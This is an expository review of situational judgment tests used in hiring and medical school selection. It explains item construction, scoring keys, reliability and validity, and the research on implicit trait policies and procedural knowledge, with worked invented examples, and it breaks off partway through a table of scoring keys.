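# Implicit trait policies and what situational judgment tests measure

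## What a situational judgment test is and what it might measure

A situational judgment test (SJT) describes a situation, usually at work, and asks the test taker to judge or choose among several possible responses. Employers use SJTs to hire and promote people, mostly for jobs that involve managing or dealing with others. Most medical and dental schools in the United Kingdom also use an SJT as part of selection, according to *Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training*. The tests cost little to give to large groups, and the scores predict job performance moderately well.

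Personnel psychologists, who study hiring and work performance, agree much less about why SJT scores predict anything. A high scorer might be helpful and conscientious, might have learned how to act effectively in such situations, or might just be good at reasoning through test questions. The people who built the most influential modern SJT did not set out to measure any of these in particular.

### The parts of an item

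An SJT is a series of items. Here is one, invented for illustration:

*You and a colleague are writing a joint report. The colleague's part is late, and the report may now miss its deadline.*

- *(a) Quietly do the colleague's part yourself.*
- *(b) Meet the colleague, offer help and agree a new date.*
- *(c) Say that it is the colleague's problem.*
- *(d) Report the colleague to the manager at once.*

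The opening sentences are the situation description, also called the item stem. Test developers usually base these descriptions on "critical incidents", which are times job holders or supervisors remember someone doing the job exceptionally well or badly. In *Literature Summary*, a guide to building SJTs written for the US Air Force, Sullivan, Whetzel and McCloy (2019) recommend about 100 words at most, because a longer description also starts to test reading and working memory.

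The response options (a) to (d) are the possible actions. A finished item normally has four or five, and they should differ in how well they would work. Experts on the job can supply both good and bad options, but developers also ask inexperienced employees. Lievens and Schäpers (2020) point out in *Situational Judgment Tests* that these employees help to produce a wider range. Sullivan and colleagues warn against making "get more information" the best option, since nearly everyone can see that it is sensible.

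Test takers then receive an instruction on how to answer. A knowledge instruction tells them to judge what they should do, by picking the best response or rating how effective each one is. A behavioral tendency instruction tells them to say what they would most likely do. Both types can be worded in several ways. *Situational Judgment Tests*, a guidance page from the US Office of Personnel Management, lists questions about the best response, the best and second-best, and the responses that the applicant would be most and least likely to make. It also lists a question about what would probably happen next, which fits neither type.

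The two instructions correspond to an older distinction in psychology between maximal performance, the best a person can do when trying, and typical performance, what the person ordinarily does. An arithmetic exam is meant to measure the first, and a questionnaire about punctuality the second. Lievens and Schäpers link the knowledge instruction to maximal performance and the behavioral tendency instruction to typical performance. Someone who dreads awkward conversations may know that (b) is the best response and still do (a). A candid answer would be (b) under the knowledge instruction and (a) under the behavioral tendency instruction, though a job applicant has a reason to answer (b) both times.

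### How answers become a score

The last part of an item is the scoring key, a set of values that the test taker never sees and that the scorer compares the answers with. Unlike an arithmetic problem, the late report has no answer that anyone can prove right, so developers need another way to set the values.

Test developers most often base the scoring key on expert judgment. Sullivan and colleagues at the Human Resources Research Organization, a US research body, want at least 15 experts to rate every option. They also ask the experts to pick the best and worst options, because the option most experts pick as best does not always have the highest average rating. A second, empirical method is to see which answers go with good performance ratings among current employees. If the employees with the best ratings tended to choose (d), then (d) would earn points, whatever the experts thought of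 it. Finally, a developer can derive the key from a theory of effective behavior. This is rare, partly because few SJTs have a theory behind them and partly because the theoretically best answer tends to be obvious.

Test takers may rate every option, rank the options, or pick the most and least effective. With ratings, the simplest score is the total distance between a person's ratings and the experts' average ratings, where smaller is better. In an example with invented numbers, Anna and Ben rate the four options from 1 (very ineffective) to 7 (very effective).

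| Response option | Experts' average | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Quietly do the colleague's part | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| (b) Meet, offer help, agree a new date | 6.5 | 6 | 7 |
| (c) Say it is the colleague's problem | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| (d) Report the colleague at once | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |

Anna's total distance from the experts is 4.0 and Ben's is 3.0, so Ben does better. Most of Anna's distance comes from (a), which she considers a good response but the experts do not.

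Lievens and Schäpers describe another way to score the same kind of answers. Here the developer first decides how strongly each option expresses some trait, and the scorer then gives credit for endorsing the options that express a lot of it. Options (a) and (b) are agreeable things to do; (c) and (d) are not. Anna's average rating is 6 for the agreeable pair and 1.5 for the disagreeable pair, a difference of 4.5. Ben's difference is only 2. On this key Anna comes out well ahead. The answers have not changed, and yet the order of the two people has reversed, so "what does the test measure?" has no answer until someone has fixed the key. (A difference like Anna's 4.5 is also one way to estimate an implicit trait policy, the weight a person gives, without stating it, to a trait when judging how effective an action is.)

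### The statistical terms

Nearly all the evidence about SJTs comes in the form of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 0 when they have no linear relation and 1 or −1 when one score determines the other exactly. If test scores correlate .30 with performance ratings, people who score one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above the mean on the test will average .30 standard deviations above the mean in their ratings. Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, the share of the differences among people on one measure that goes along with differences on the other. For *r* = .30 that is .09, or 9 percent. Correlations this small are common in personnel selection. OPM's *Designing an Assessment Strategy* puts the usual ceiling for a single assessment at a correlation of about .50 and treats .30 or more as useful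 in most circumstances.

A test's criterion-related validity is the correlation between its scores and an outcome that matters, such as rated job performance. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the attribute, or construct, that they are believed to reflect, such as conscientiousness or general mental ability. A test can have considerable criterion-related validity while its construct validity is unknown, and this has been roughly true of SJTs for much of their history.

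Reliability is the extent to which the same people would get about the same scores if they took the test again or took an equivalent version. It runs from 0, where scores are pure chance, to 1. OPM regards values above .70 as acceptable for most purposes, but SJTs often fall short of that. Sullivan and colleagues cite a review of studies published since 1990 in which the average was .57 for coefficient alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly a test's items correlate with one another. Whetzel and McDaniel (2009), in *Situational judgment tests*, consider alpha the wrong statistic for SJTs. If the items measure several different attributes, they will correlate weakly even when each person's score is perfectly stable, and alpha will be too low. Whetzel and McDaniel prefer to estimate reliability by having people take the test twice. But in the review that Sullivan and colleagues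 cite, the average from repeated testing was only .61. That average comes from just eight samples, but it suggests that mixed content doesn't fully explain the low alphas and that SJT scores are also rather noisy.

Noise in either measure weakens a correlation, and researchers often try to undo this statistically. The correction for measurement error divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliabilities of the two measures:

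$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities. Some researchers correct for only one of the measures. If an SJT correlates .20 with supervisors' ratings and the ratings have a reliability of .64, correcting for the ratings alone gives .20 / .80 = .25. The corrected figure estimates how the test would relate to performance if supervisors rated without error. An employer has only real supervisors and real test scores, so corrected and uncorrected figures answer different questions, and one should not compare a corrected figure from one study with an uncorrected figure from another.

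The formula also explains why low reliability limits validity. Apart from chance, a test with a reliability of .61 cannot correlate above about .78 (the square root of .61) with any other measure.

Most of the research describes personality using the Big Five, a model that sorts traits into five broad dimensions: agreeableness (being considerate and cooperative), conscientiousness (being orderly and dependable), extraversion, openness to experience, and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). Researchers usually measure these traits with questionnaires in which people describe themselves. In this report, "disposition" means a lasting tendency of this kind.

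### From the 1920s to the low-fidelity simulation

Questions about imagined situations are older than the SJT. Whetzel and McDaniel mention a US civil service examination of 1873 that asked future trade-mark examiners what they would do about a bank's application, and Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence scale, which asked children how they should treat a person who had offended them and came to apologize. Neither offered response options. The first widely used test with response options was probably "Judgment in Social Situations", a subtest of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test of the 1920s. It gave several solutions to each problem and counted one as correct. US Army psychologists wrote similar tests during the Second World War, and several tests of supervisory potential appeared from the 1940s on.

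These early tests tended to meet the objection that they measured intelligence. McDaniel, Morgeson, Finnegan and colleagues (2001) reviewed them in *Use of Situational Judgment Tests to Predict Job Performance*. The George Washington test reflected general intelligence and no separate social intelligence. Scores on the Practical Judgment Test and the Supervisory Practices Test correlated with intelligence tests. One reviewer concluded that *How Supervise?*, a test of insight into human relations at work, was essentially an intelligence test.

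Modern research on situational judgment tests starts with a 1990 article by Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter. Motowidlo later explained, with Lievens, in *Situational Judgment Tests* (2016) that the work began as a consulting job for clients who wanted a paper-and-pencil supplement to a structured interview. The developers wanted the test to predict how well people would deal with others at work, for example by leading them or being sensitive to them, and how well they would solve problems, for example by being thorough and resourceful. These are areas of job performance rather than psychological attributes that the items were meant to isolate.

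The rationale came from work simulations. An assessment center, for example, might have a candidate play out a meeting with an actor in the role of the late colleague while observers take notes. Such simulations rely on behavioral consistency, the idea that a sample of what people do now predicts what they will do later in similar circumstances. They have high fidelity, meaning that they closely resemble the job, but they are expensive. Motowidlo and his co-authors wanted to know how much fidelity a simulation needs to predict anything. Their "low-fidelity simulation" replaced the actor with a written description, and the candidate's behavior with a choice of the best and worst options from a list. Whetzel and McDaniel report that, among managers from seven companies, scores correlated with various measures of job performance at levels from the .20s to the .40s.

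But the rationale fits the test less well than it fits the role play. Someone who ticks (b) has not met the colleague, offered help or agreed on a date. Ticking (b) is a sample of how people judge, or of what they claim they would do, and it is not obvious why judgment on paper should be consistent with action in an office. The 1990 article left that open, remarking that it "might be interesting eventually to discover what constructs" went with the behavior sampled. Many researchers then copied or modified the method, mostly to improve prediction, and in 2007 the psychologist Frank Landy still called SJTs "psychometric alchemy".

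### Three answers

If the score reflects a disposition, Anna rates (a) and (b) highly because she is agreeable, and she would do something similar in a real office. Scores should then correlate with a personality questionnaire about as strongly as two questionnaires for the same trait do. Items that reflect the same trait should correlate with one another. The behavioral tendency instruction should reveal the trait more clearly than the knowledge instruction, and years of job experience should make little difference. The scores should also be best at predicting typical behavior, meaning what people do on an ordinary day when nobody is grading them.

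The score may instead reflect procedural knowledge, which means knowing how to act effectively in a given kind of situation. On this view, Ben scores well because he has learned, at work or long before, that quietly doing other people's work causes trouble later. Teaching and relevant experience should raise scores, and a disagreeable person who has learned what works could do as well as an agreeable one. The knowledge instruction would be the natural one to use. Such knowledge should help predict job performance, because people cannot reliably choose an effective action that they do not recognize as effective. The prediction should be imperfect, though, since people who know that (b) is best may still not do it. Lievens and Motowidlo defend this answer. On their account, personality and ability still matter because they help people acquire the knowledge, so both should correlate modestly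 with SJT scores. This is hard to test, because a test that measured a little of each attribute would also be expected to show modest correlations with several of them.

The early history suggests that SJTs measure general ability. On this view, bright people do well because they read the item carefully, think through the consequences of each option and guess what the experts would prefer. Scores should then correlate with intelligence tests nearly as strongly as intelligence tests do with one another, and an employer who already had an intelligence score would gain almost nothing from adding an SJT. Robert Sternberg and his colleagues, however, reported that scores on their Tacit Knowledge Inventory for Managers, a test with longer and more detailed scenarios, were unrelated to general ability. They took such tests to measure a separate practical intelligence. Whetzel and McDaniel are not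 persuaded, in part because the samples included Yale undergraduates, nearly all of whom would do well on an intelligence test. When people hardly differ on one measure, it can hardly correlate with another, a problem psychologists call range restriction.

The three answers can all be partly true, even of a single response option. Whetzel and McDaniel illustrate this with their own item about a threatened deadline, in which one option is to update the supervisor and voice concern. A test taker might rate that action as effective because they are intelligent, conscientious, or both. The same ambiguity applies to option (b) in the late-report item. Many researchers accept that SJTs measure a mixture. For instance, *Using selection tests to hire autistic employees* treats them as measures of both personality and general mental ability, and perhaps some social judgment.

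Correlations alone will not separate the attributes mixed together in an SJT score. Lievens and Motowidlo observe that for years researchers reported which traits correlated with SJT scores as though this settled what the tests measured. But a bathroom scale's readings correlate with height, and the scale does not measure height. The correlations with traits were also too low to support the claim that SJTs measure those traits, and nobody had a theory that predicted which attributes should correlate with the scores and which should not. Such a theory would have to explain how a person reads "quietly do the colleague's part yourself" and arrives at a rating of 6 or 3.

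## Implicit trait policies and how personality shapes them

Motowidlo, Hooper and Jackson (2006), in *Implicit policies about relations between personality traits and behavioral effectiveness*, offered a theory of how people make such ratings. In their theory, response options express traits, as (a) and (b) in the late-report item express agreeableness. Test takers notice these traits, much as people do when they watch one another, and give them some weight in judging whether an action would work. The weight a person gives agreeableness is their implicit trait policy (ITP) for that trait. Anna seems to give agreeableness more weight than Ben does.

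In symbols, a simple version for one person and one trait is

$$R_j = a + w\,T_j + e_j$$

where $R_j$ is the person's effectiveness rating of option $j$, $T_j$ is how strongly the option expresses the trait, and $w$ is the policy. The constant $a$ reflects how generous the person is with ratings in general. Everything else goes into $e_j$, including knowledge of the particular job, other traits that the option expresses, and carelessness. A person has a separate policy for each trait, and a policy can be negative. Someone who believes that talkative, forceful people make things worse has a negative policy for extraversion.

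The policy is implicit because nobody asks test takers to state it. They rate specific actions, not the general claim that agreeable behavior is effective, and they may not know that they lean one way or the other. The researcher infers from the ratings how much weight each person gives to agreeableness.

### Policy capturing and the accentuation effect

Policy capturing is a standard technique in judgment research for working out from people's ratings how much weight they give to different features. A judge rates many cases whose features the researcher knows. A recruiter, for instance, might rate fifty applications that differ in grades and experience. A regression of the ratings on those features then estimates how much each one counted. The recruiter may have relied almost entirely on grades while sincerely believing that they hardly mattered. In an SJT, the cases are the response options,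 and the features are the traits those options express.

Policy capturing lets a researcher find the weight, but it doesn't explain why the weight would depend on the judge's own personality. To explain that, Motowidlo and colleagues used the accentuation effect, which the social psychologist Henri Tajfel described in 1957. When the more valuable objects in a series also tend to be larger, as with coins, people exaggerate the differences in size. On the 2006 account, implicit trait policies are a variant of this effect. Agreeableness matters more to agreeable people, so the gap in effectiveness between a considerate action and a rude one should look wider to them.

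Agreeable people should rate considerate actions higher than disagreeable people do, and inconsiderate actions lower. This is a more specific prediction than that they are generous raters. In the equation, their $w$ should be larger, but their $a$ need not be. Kammrath and Scholer (2011), in *The Pollyanna Myth*, found a similar pattern outside SJTs. Across four studies, more agreeable people made more extreme social judgments, not simply more positive ones. But these studies examined how people judge good and bad treatment of others, and someone can condemn a rude act without expecting it to fail.

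### Dispositional fit

Motowidlo had proposed a related idea, "dispositional fit", in 2003. *Prosocial implicit trait policies underlie performance on different situational judgment tests* (Motowidlo, Lievens and Ghosh, 2018) describes it as people's tendency to believe that behavior expressing their own traits is effective in interpersonal situations like those in SJTs. For example, an agreeable person prefers to handle a quarrel gently and also thinks that gentleness works.

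Whether that belief helps on a test depends on the scoring key. If the agreeable options are the more effective ones, agreeable people are more likely than others to recognize this and will score higher. If the agreeable options work badly, the same belief should lower their scores. Freudenstein (2020), in *Underlying Psychological Processes of Situational Judgment Tests*, mentions negotiations, where agreeable behavior may bring a poor result even though it would settle some conflicts within a team. Agreeableness influences the belief, which influences people's ratings, and the ratings earn points only where the experts agree with them. The theory can therefore explain why agreeableness correlates with SJT scores without supposing that the tests measure it.

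Personality is also only one source of the belief. Parents, schools and experience outside any particular job teach people when kindness or assertiveness is effective. A person's position in an organization may also matter. Freudenstein cites a 2008 study in which Motowidlo and Peterson found that prison inmates had stronger policies for agreeableness than correctional officers did when both groups judged the officers' job. The five-factor theory of personality separates inborn or early "basic tendencies" from the habits and attitudes people acquire, and a policy belongs with the acquired part.

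So the theory predicts a positive correlation, well below 1, between a trait and the matching policy. It does not specify how far below 1, so it is hard to refute with a low positive correlation.

### Two scores from one set of answers

A second invented item makes the difference between holding a policy and knowing what works easier to see.

*A customer phones ten minutes before closing time, upset about a mistake on a bill.*

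One group of raters has judged how prosocial (helpful, considerate and cooperative) each option is, and experts in the job have judged how effective each one is. Carla and David are the test takers. All ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Response option | Prosociality | Experts' effectiveness | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stay late and go through the whole bill together | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
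| (b) Apologize, correct the mistake and promise a call in the morning | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| (c) Ask for the complaint in writing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| (d) Explain that the office is closing and ask the customer to call tomorrow | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Correlating a person's ratings with the prosociality column gives the prosocial policy. Every column has a mean of 4, so the arithmetic is short. Carla's ratings differ from her mean by 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the prosociality values differ from theirs by 2, 1, −1 and −2. The correlation is the sum of the products, divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

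$$r = \frac{(3)(2)+(1)(1)+(-1)(-1)+(-3)(-2)}{\sqrt{20 \times 10}} = \frac{14}{14.14} = .99$$

Correlating the same ratings with the experts' column gives a score for procedural knowledge, which an ordinary SJT score is meant to reflect. Carla's sum of products is now 10, so her knowledge score is 10 / 14.14 = .71. The same steps give David a policy score of 4 / 8.94 = .45 and a knowledge score of 8 / 8.94 = .89.

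| | Prosocial policy | Procedural knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | .99 | .71 |
| David | .45 | .89 |

Carla's policy is much stronger than David's, but his knowledge is better. He agrees with the experts that staying late is not the best response and that a plain request to call tomorrow does less harm than a demand for paperwork. Carla still does respectably on knowledge because the two keys, the prosociality and effectiveness columns, correlate .80. Someone who knew nothing about this office and rated the options only by how prosocial they were would therefore get a knowledge score of .80.

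Some researchers instead calculate the policy as a difference score, as in the example of Anna and Ben, which gives 4 for Carla and 2 for David. The choice matters a little, because a correlation ignores how far apart the ratings are. If a cautious person rated the options 5, 4.5, 3.5 and 3, the ratings would correlate perfectly with prosociality, but the weight $w$ would be only .5, compared with 1.4 for Carla. Accentuation means seeing wider gaps, so the difference score is closer to the original idea.

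### Students, role plays and leaders

In two of the three student studies reported in their 2006 article, Motowidlo and colleagues compared undergraduates' policies with their scores on a personality questionnaire. The average correlation between trait and matching policy was .31 for agreeableness and .37 for extraversion, but conscientious students did not give reliably more weight to conscientiousness. Even the correlations for agreeableness and extraversion correspond to only about 10 and 14 percent of the variance, so a policy score is a poor substitute for a personality score.

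The third study was about behavior. According to Oostrom, Born and colleagues (2012), in *Implicit Trait Policies in Multimedia Situational Judgment Tests for Leadership Skills*, 99 undergraduates took an SJT and then acted in a role play. The policy for agreeableness correlated .33 on average with how agreeably they behaved, and it still predicted this behavior after Motowidlo and his co-authors controlled for the students' self-rated agreeableness. This is fairly good evidence that the policy score carries some information that a questionnaire misses. But the policy for extraversion did not predict extraverted behavior. Motowidlo and his co-authors suggested that this was because their SJT dealt with taking charge and standing up for oneself, while the role play brought out enthusiasm and talkativeness. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and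 it would mean that people have several policies for extraversion.

The design of the agreeableness test also limits what can be inferred from its scores. Motowidlo and his co-authors wrote it specially, with 22 situations about working with people and four options for each. Every option was clearly high or clearly low in agreeableness. Freudenstein points out that in tests of this design, the options high in the trait are always the effective ones. The keys for agreeableness and effectiveness then coincide, so the test cannot distinguish someone like Carla from someone who simply knows the right answers.

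Oostrom and her colleagues gave an SJT to 180 employed candidates at a Dutch consultancy, about half of whom hoped for a promotion. The candidates watched 17 video scenes in which a leader faces a problem and rated the effectiveness of four responses to each. Fifteen experts supplied a separate key for effectiveness. Four other experts rated how extraverted and how conscientious each of the 68 responses was. A candidate's implicit policy for each trait was the correlation between the candidate's effectiveness ratings and these four experts' ratings of that trait.

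Extraversion and conscientiousness each correlated .19 with the matching policy. The correlation for extraversion was about half that in the student studies, and the 2006 article had not found a link for conscientiousness. Leadership experience correlated .23 with the policy for extraversion, slightly more than extraversion itself did. This fits the claim that people learn their policies from experience as well as developing them from their own personality.

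The averages are more surprising than the correlations. The mean policy was .46 for conscientiousness but −.15 for extraversion, so the typical candidate thought the more extraverted responses were slightly *less* effective. With a correlation of .19 and a standard deviation of .13, candidates one standard deviation above the mean in extraversion would still average about −.13. Extraverts therefore also tended to think extraverted leadership was less effective, though not quite as strongly as other candidates did. These results are consistent with dispositional fit as a claim about differences between people, but not with the simpler claim that people think their own kind of behavior is effective.

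Oostrom and her colleagues also collected ratings of the candidates' leadership from 97 peers and 71 supervisors. The policy for extraversion explained another 3 percent of the variance in peers' ratings after sex, age, leadership experience and self-described extraversion. It did not add a statistically reliable amount to the prediction of supervisors' ratings, and the policy for conscientiousness did not do so for either group. They note that their samples of raters were small. They also fitted the whole theory as one statistical model, with traits and experience leading to policies, policies to SJT scores, and SJT scores to rated leadership. The fit was acceptable and every link was positive. But these are correlations, and a person who came to believe in taking charge might then start to describe themselves as an extravert.

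### Prosocial policies in ordinary tests

Most SJTs are not designed around a trait. In the 2018 study, Motowidlo and colleagues tested whether such SJTs still reflect prosocial policies when their content is interpersonal. They gave 294 undergraduates three of these tests: the management test from the 1990 article that revived the method, a test about situations on a university campus, and the Team Role Test, about working in teams. The students also completed an agreeableness questionnaire and rated 40 single actions by doctors, lawyers, engineers and volunteers, as a separate measure of a general prosocial policy.

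Five student raters judged how prosocial each response option in the three tests was. Each participant could then receive a policy score and a knowledge score for each test, as Carla and David did. Finally, Motowidlo and his co-authors predicted each knowledge score from the policy score for the same test and kept the residual, the part that the policy score did not predict.

| | Management test | Student test | Team test |
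|---|---|---|---|
| Options' prosociality with their effectiveness | .59 | .29 | .75 |
| Agreeableness with prosocial policy | .37 | .40 | .26 |
| Agreeableness with knowledge score | .33 | .21 | .20 |
| Agreeableness with knowledge score, policy removed | .09 | .03 | −.11 |

The top row describes the tests, not the people who took them. In all three tests, the more prosocial options tended to be more effective, strongly in the team test and weakly in the student test. Agreeable students got higher knowledge scores on all three, but this advantage almost disappeared once the policy was removed from the scores. Removing it also weakened the correlations between tests, which ranged from .29 to .41 for the knowledge scores and from .00 to .19 for the residuals.

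Motowidlo and his co-authors conclude that prosocial policies are what these tests have in common, and that agreeable people do well because they are more likely to hold such policies. The explanation is appealing because it would account for both the trait correlations and the overlap between tests about quite different jobs. How strongly the data support it depends mostly on what "removing" the policy means.

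### What removing the policy can show

A test's policy score and knowledge score come from the same answers. If a student picks option (b) in the billing item by accident, both scores go up because (b) is prosocial and effective, even though the student used neither a belief nor any knowledge.

Freudenstein studied this problem by simulating answers for samples of 50 to 1,000 people and scoring them with pairs of keys that correlated from 0 to .90. Even when the answers had no internal consistency, the two scores correlated across people, on average exactly as much as the two keys did. More consistent answers raised the correlation, whether the simulated consistency was in the policy score or the knowledge score. We therefore cannot tell from a high correlation between the two scores which process produced the answers.

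The 2018 results look much as expected from the simulation. In the three tests, the keys correlated .59, .29 and .75, and the students' two scores correlated .73, .47 and .91. The scores correlated more strongly than the keys in each test, but some difference of this kind is normal whenever people answer with any consistency.

This matters for the last row of the table, because the correlation that remains after removal follows directly from three others:

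$$r_{\text{remaining}} = \frac{r_{AK} - r_{AP}\, r_{PK}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{PK}^2}}$$

Here $A$ is agreeableness, $K$ the knowledge score and $P$ the policy score. For the management test this gives (.33 − .37 × .73) / .68, or about .09, as reported. The drop from .33 is so large partly because $r_{PK}$ is .73, and $r_{PK}$ is bound to be considerable because both scores come from the same answers. In the team test $r_{PK}$ is .91, so removing the policy score leaves less than a fifth of the variance in knowledge scores. The calculation shows that the agreeable students' advantage lies in the part of the key that rewards prosocial options, but it cannot establish that a *belief* in prosocial action led the students to those options.

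This objection does not apply to some of the results. A separate questionnaire measured agreeableness, so shared answers do not explain its correlations of .26 to .40 with the policy scores. They also do not explain the correlations of .32, .15 and .46 between the general prosocial policy, from the 40 single actions, and the knowledge scores on the three other tests. Students who thought that considerate doctors and lawyers were effective did better on tests about managers and teams. Motowidlo and colleagues acknowledge that careless students may have inflated these figures, because someone who is not trying will do badly on everything.

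Another difficulty is that the management and student tests used behavioral tendency instructions, which ask what students would do. An agreeable student can choose the considerate option because that is how they behave, without having any view on whether it works. Calling the resulting score a "policy" assumes the belief that the study was supposed to find. Only the team test had students rate effectiveness, and there agreeableness had its weakest correlation with the policy score. This is consistent with SJT scores in general, which correlate more with agreeableness under behavioral tendency instructions than under knowledge instructions. Motowidlo and his co-authors also could not find a scoring key for the student test, so they counted an option as good if at least 30 percent of the sample chose it. "Knowledge" on that test therefore means agreement with other students.

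The study's own statistical models support a similar conclusion. At a reviewer's suggestion, Motowidlo and his co-authors fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions in which each path stands for a direct effect. In the version that matched their theory, agreeableness affects the general prosocial policy, which affects the policy on each test, which in turn affects the knowledge score on that test. All the paths were statistically reliable, but the model as a whole fitted poorly. One reason is that it implies much weaker correlations between agreeableness and the test policies than the study found. Agreeableness had a path of .25 to the general policy, which had a path of .33 to the management policy, so the model implies a correlation of .25 × .33 = .08 between agreeableness and the management policy. The actual correlation was .37. For the student test, the model implies a correlation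 of about .06, but the actual one was .40.

Motowidlo and his co-authors then added direct paths from agreeableness to the policies on the three tests. The paths were .31 for the management test, .37 for the student test and .15 for the team test, all statistically reliable. Adding them improved the fit considerably, but it remained poor by the usual standards. The researchers argue that the direct paths make sense within their theory. As they had predicted, agreeableness had no reliable direct path to any of the knowledge scores, though the shared answers make that result less impressive.

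A policy that is specific to one test and depends little on a general belief is consistent with people adjusting their policies to different jobs. But one would also expect the direct paths if agreeable students had simply described their own agreeable behavior, and the two tests with strong paths are the ones on which students were asked to describe their own behavior. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were only three tests and they differ in many other ways.

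### Whether different measures find the same policy

If people have an implicit policy for agreeableness, two tests that measure it should rank them in much the same order. *On the Construct-Related Validity of Implicit Trait Policies* (Freudenstein, Mussel and Krumm, 2023) tests this most directly and is the main empirical challenge to the theory. The earlier version in Freudenstein's dissertation gives the details.

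They recruited working adults online and analyzed answers from 339 of them. Everyone rated the effectiveness of response options, so the problem with behavioral tendency instructions does not arise. Three sets of items measured the policy for agreeableness, including a six-item version of the 2006 test, and three measured the policy for conscientiousness. Participants also completed a questionnaire about their own personalities. Having several measures for each of the two traits makes it possible to check whether measures of the same policy give similar results (convergent validity) and measures of different policies give different results (discriminant validity).

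The measures of the agreeableness policy correlated only .22 with one another on average, no better than their .23 correlation with agreeableness as self-described on an ordinary questionnaire. The agreeableness policy from a test about teamwork correlated .10 with the agreeableness policy from the shortened 2006 test, but .38 with the *conscientiousness* policy from the same teamwork test. Across all the measures, policies for different traits correlated .21 on average, nearly as much as the agreeableness policies correlated with one another. A statistical model with one common policy fitted the data slightly better than a model with separate policies for the two traits.

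Conscientiousness did better, with its three measures correlating .37 on average. In the model with two policies, they shared 41 percent of their true-score variance (the variance left after removing measurement error), while the measures for agreeableness shared only 14 percent. The rest was specific to individual tests. This result is odd because conscientiousness was the trait without support in 2006. One possible reason is that the trait key and the effectiveness key correlated .99 on the four conscientious or unconscientious options that represented the Team Role Test, so a high score could reflect a belief in conscientiousness or just a good understanding of teamwork.

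The measures were short and noisy, with reliabilities between .46 and .72. Correcting for measurement error raises the average correlation to about .74 for conscientiousness, which is respectable, but only to about .36 for agreeableness. Measurement error therefore does not fully explain the low correlation for the agreeableness measures.

Stronger defences of the theory concern the measures used. One set of items came from a test for the HEXACO model, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five in which agreeableness is mostly about patience and forgiveness. For the two teamwork tests, raters worked out only afterwards which traits the options expressed, and they often disagreed. Only one measure came from a test designed to measure a policy, and it was a shortened version. None came from a test made up of single actions, such as the 40-item measure in the 2018 study. Freudenstein, who thanks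 Motowidlo and Lievens for their comments on a draft, accepts much of this. He writes that the results concern the current ways of measuring policies and do not settle whether policies exist. The published article also limits its conclusion to the measures it examined.

Motowidlo and his co-authors introduced implicit trait policies to explain SJT scores, and so far researchers have measured them only with SJTs. If measures of a policy depend mostly on which test supplied the items, saying that someone has a strong policy for agreeableness may mean little more than that she liked the agreeable options on that test.

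Freudenstein's data also offer some evidence that policies are closer to knowledge than to blanket beliefs. A person with a blanket belief in agreeableness should favor agreeable options even when they are ineffective. In the teamwork test, options that were both effective and high in the trait, or both ineffective and low in it, had an average loading of .39 on the common policy factors, meaning that they were fairly closely related to what the measures of a policy had in common. The average was only .14 for options whose effectiveness and trait level did not match. People thus seemed to favor the trait mainly where it was effective, which suggests that they had learned something about when it works. A stricter test, along lines that Pretsch and Schmitt proposed in 2017, would vary traits and consequences systematically across the options. If dispositional fit is right, agreeable people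 should lose points specifically on items where the kind response fails.

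## General and job-specific knowledge of effective behavior

Lievens and Motowidlo propose that people bring some of their procedural knowledge, including knowledge of when a trait works, to a job and learn the rest there. An employer hiring school leavers would want to know how much each part matters, since school leavers have only the knowledge they bring with them.

### Two parts of procedural knowledge

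General domain knowledge is knowledge of when expressing a trait is effective, which people gain before and outside any particular job. It comes from the same sources as implicit trait policies, namely upbringing, schooling and personality. Parents, for instance, may tell children to help people in need and not to hold grudges. Much of this is still conjecture, and Lievens and Motowidlo call for biographical research on which experiences teach people such beliefs.

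Job-specific knowledge is knowledge of effective behavior that people learn only in a particular job or one like it. In the invented billing item, anyone brought up to be considerate can see that asking for the complaint in writing is a poor response. But a clerk may need months in that office to learn that promising a call in the morning works better than going through the whole bill at closing time. Motowidlo and Beier (2010), in *Differentiating Specific Job Knowledge From Implicit Trait Policies in Procedural Knowledge*, applied this distinction between general and job-specific knowledge to SJTs. The distinction comes from research on learning, which separates what people already know about a subject from the details they add later.

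An implicit trait policy counts as general domain knowledge only when it is correct. If considerate behavior improves nursing, nurses who give it weight know more than nurses who don't. Lievens and Motowidlo therefore limit their definition to jobs that require the trait, and someone has to establish that a job does so before calling a high score knowledge.

Personality and cognitive ability are causes of this knowledge, but the test does not measure them directly. Motowidlo and colleagues (2018) allowed that one could reasonably say an SJT "measures" a trait if its scores were closely enough related to that trait. Their correlations between agreeableness and knowledge scores, .20 to .33, are far too low to meet that condition.

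Motowidlo and his colleagues have changed how they distinguish general from job-specific knowledge. In a 2006 book chapter, Motowidlo, Hooper and Jackson treated experience as a cause of both implicit trait policies and procedural knowledge. In 2016, Lievens and Motowidlo wrote that general domain knowledge does not come from experience in specific jobs. In 2018, Motowidlo and colleagues proposed that people have a generic policy and modify it for different occupations, which gives job experience a role again.

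The evidence favors the looser versions. Oostrom and colleagues cite a study of 71 undergraduates in which customer service experience correlated .21 with the policy for agreeableness. *Trait and Experiential Antecedents of Indian Medical Students' Prosocial Knowledge* reports that, among 310 students, those who saw their supervisors as more prosocial tended to have more prosocial knowledge. The data come from a single point in time, so students who believe in kindness may instead notice more of it in their supervisors. Still, it seems safer to define general knowledge as what carries over from one job to another than as what people knew before they had a job.

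### Three scoring keys for one set of answers

To separate the two parts, Motowidlo and Beier reused data from the 1990 article on the low-fidelity simulation. According to Oostrom and colleagues, they used data from 115 employees, whose supervisors had rated them on ten kinds of workplace behavior. Motowidlo and Beier scored the employees' original answers with three different keys.

| Scoring key | Who supplied the values | What a high score should reflect |
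|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of each option | Experts on the job | General and job-specific knowledge |
| Effectiveness of each option | Undergraduates | General knowledge |
| Traits each option expresses | Graduate students | Implicit trait policies |

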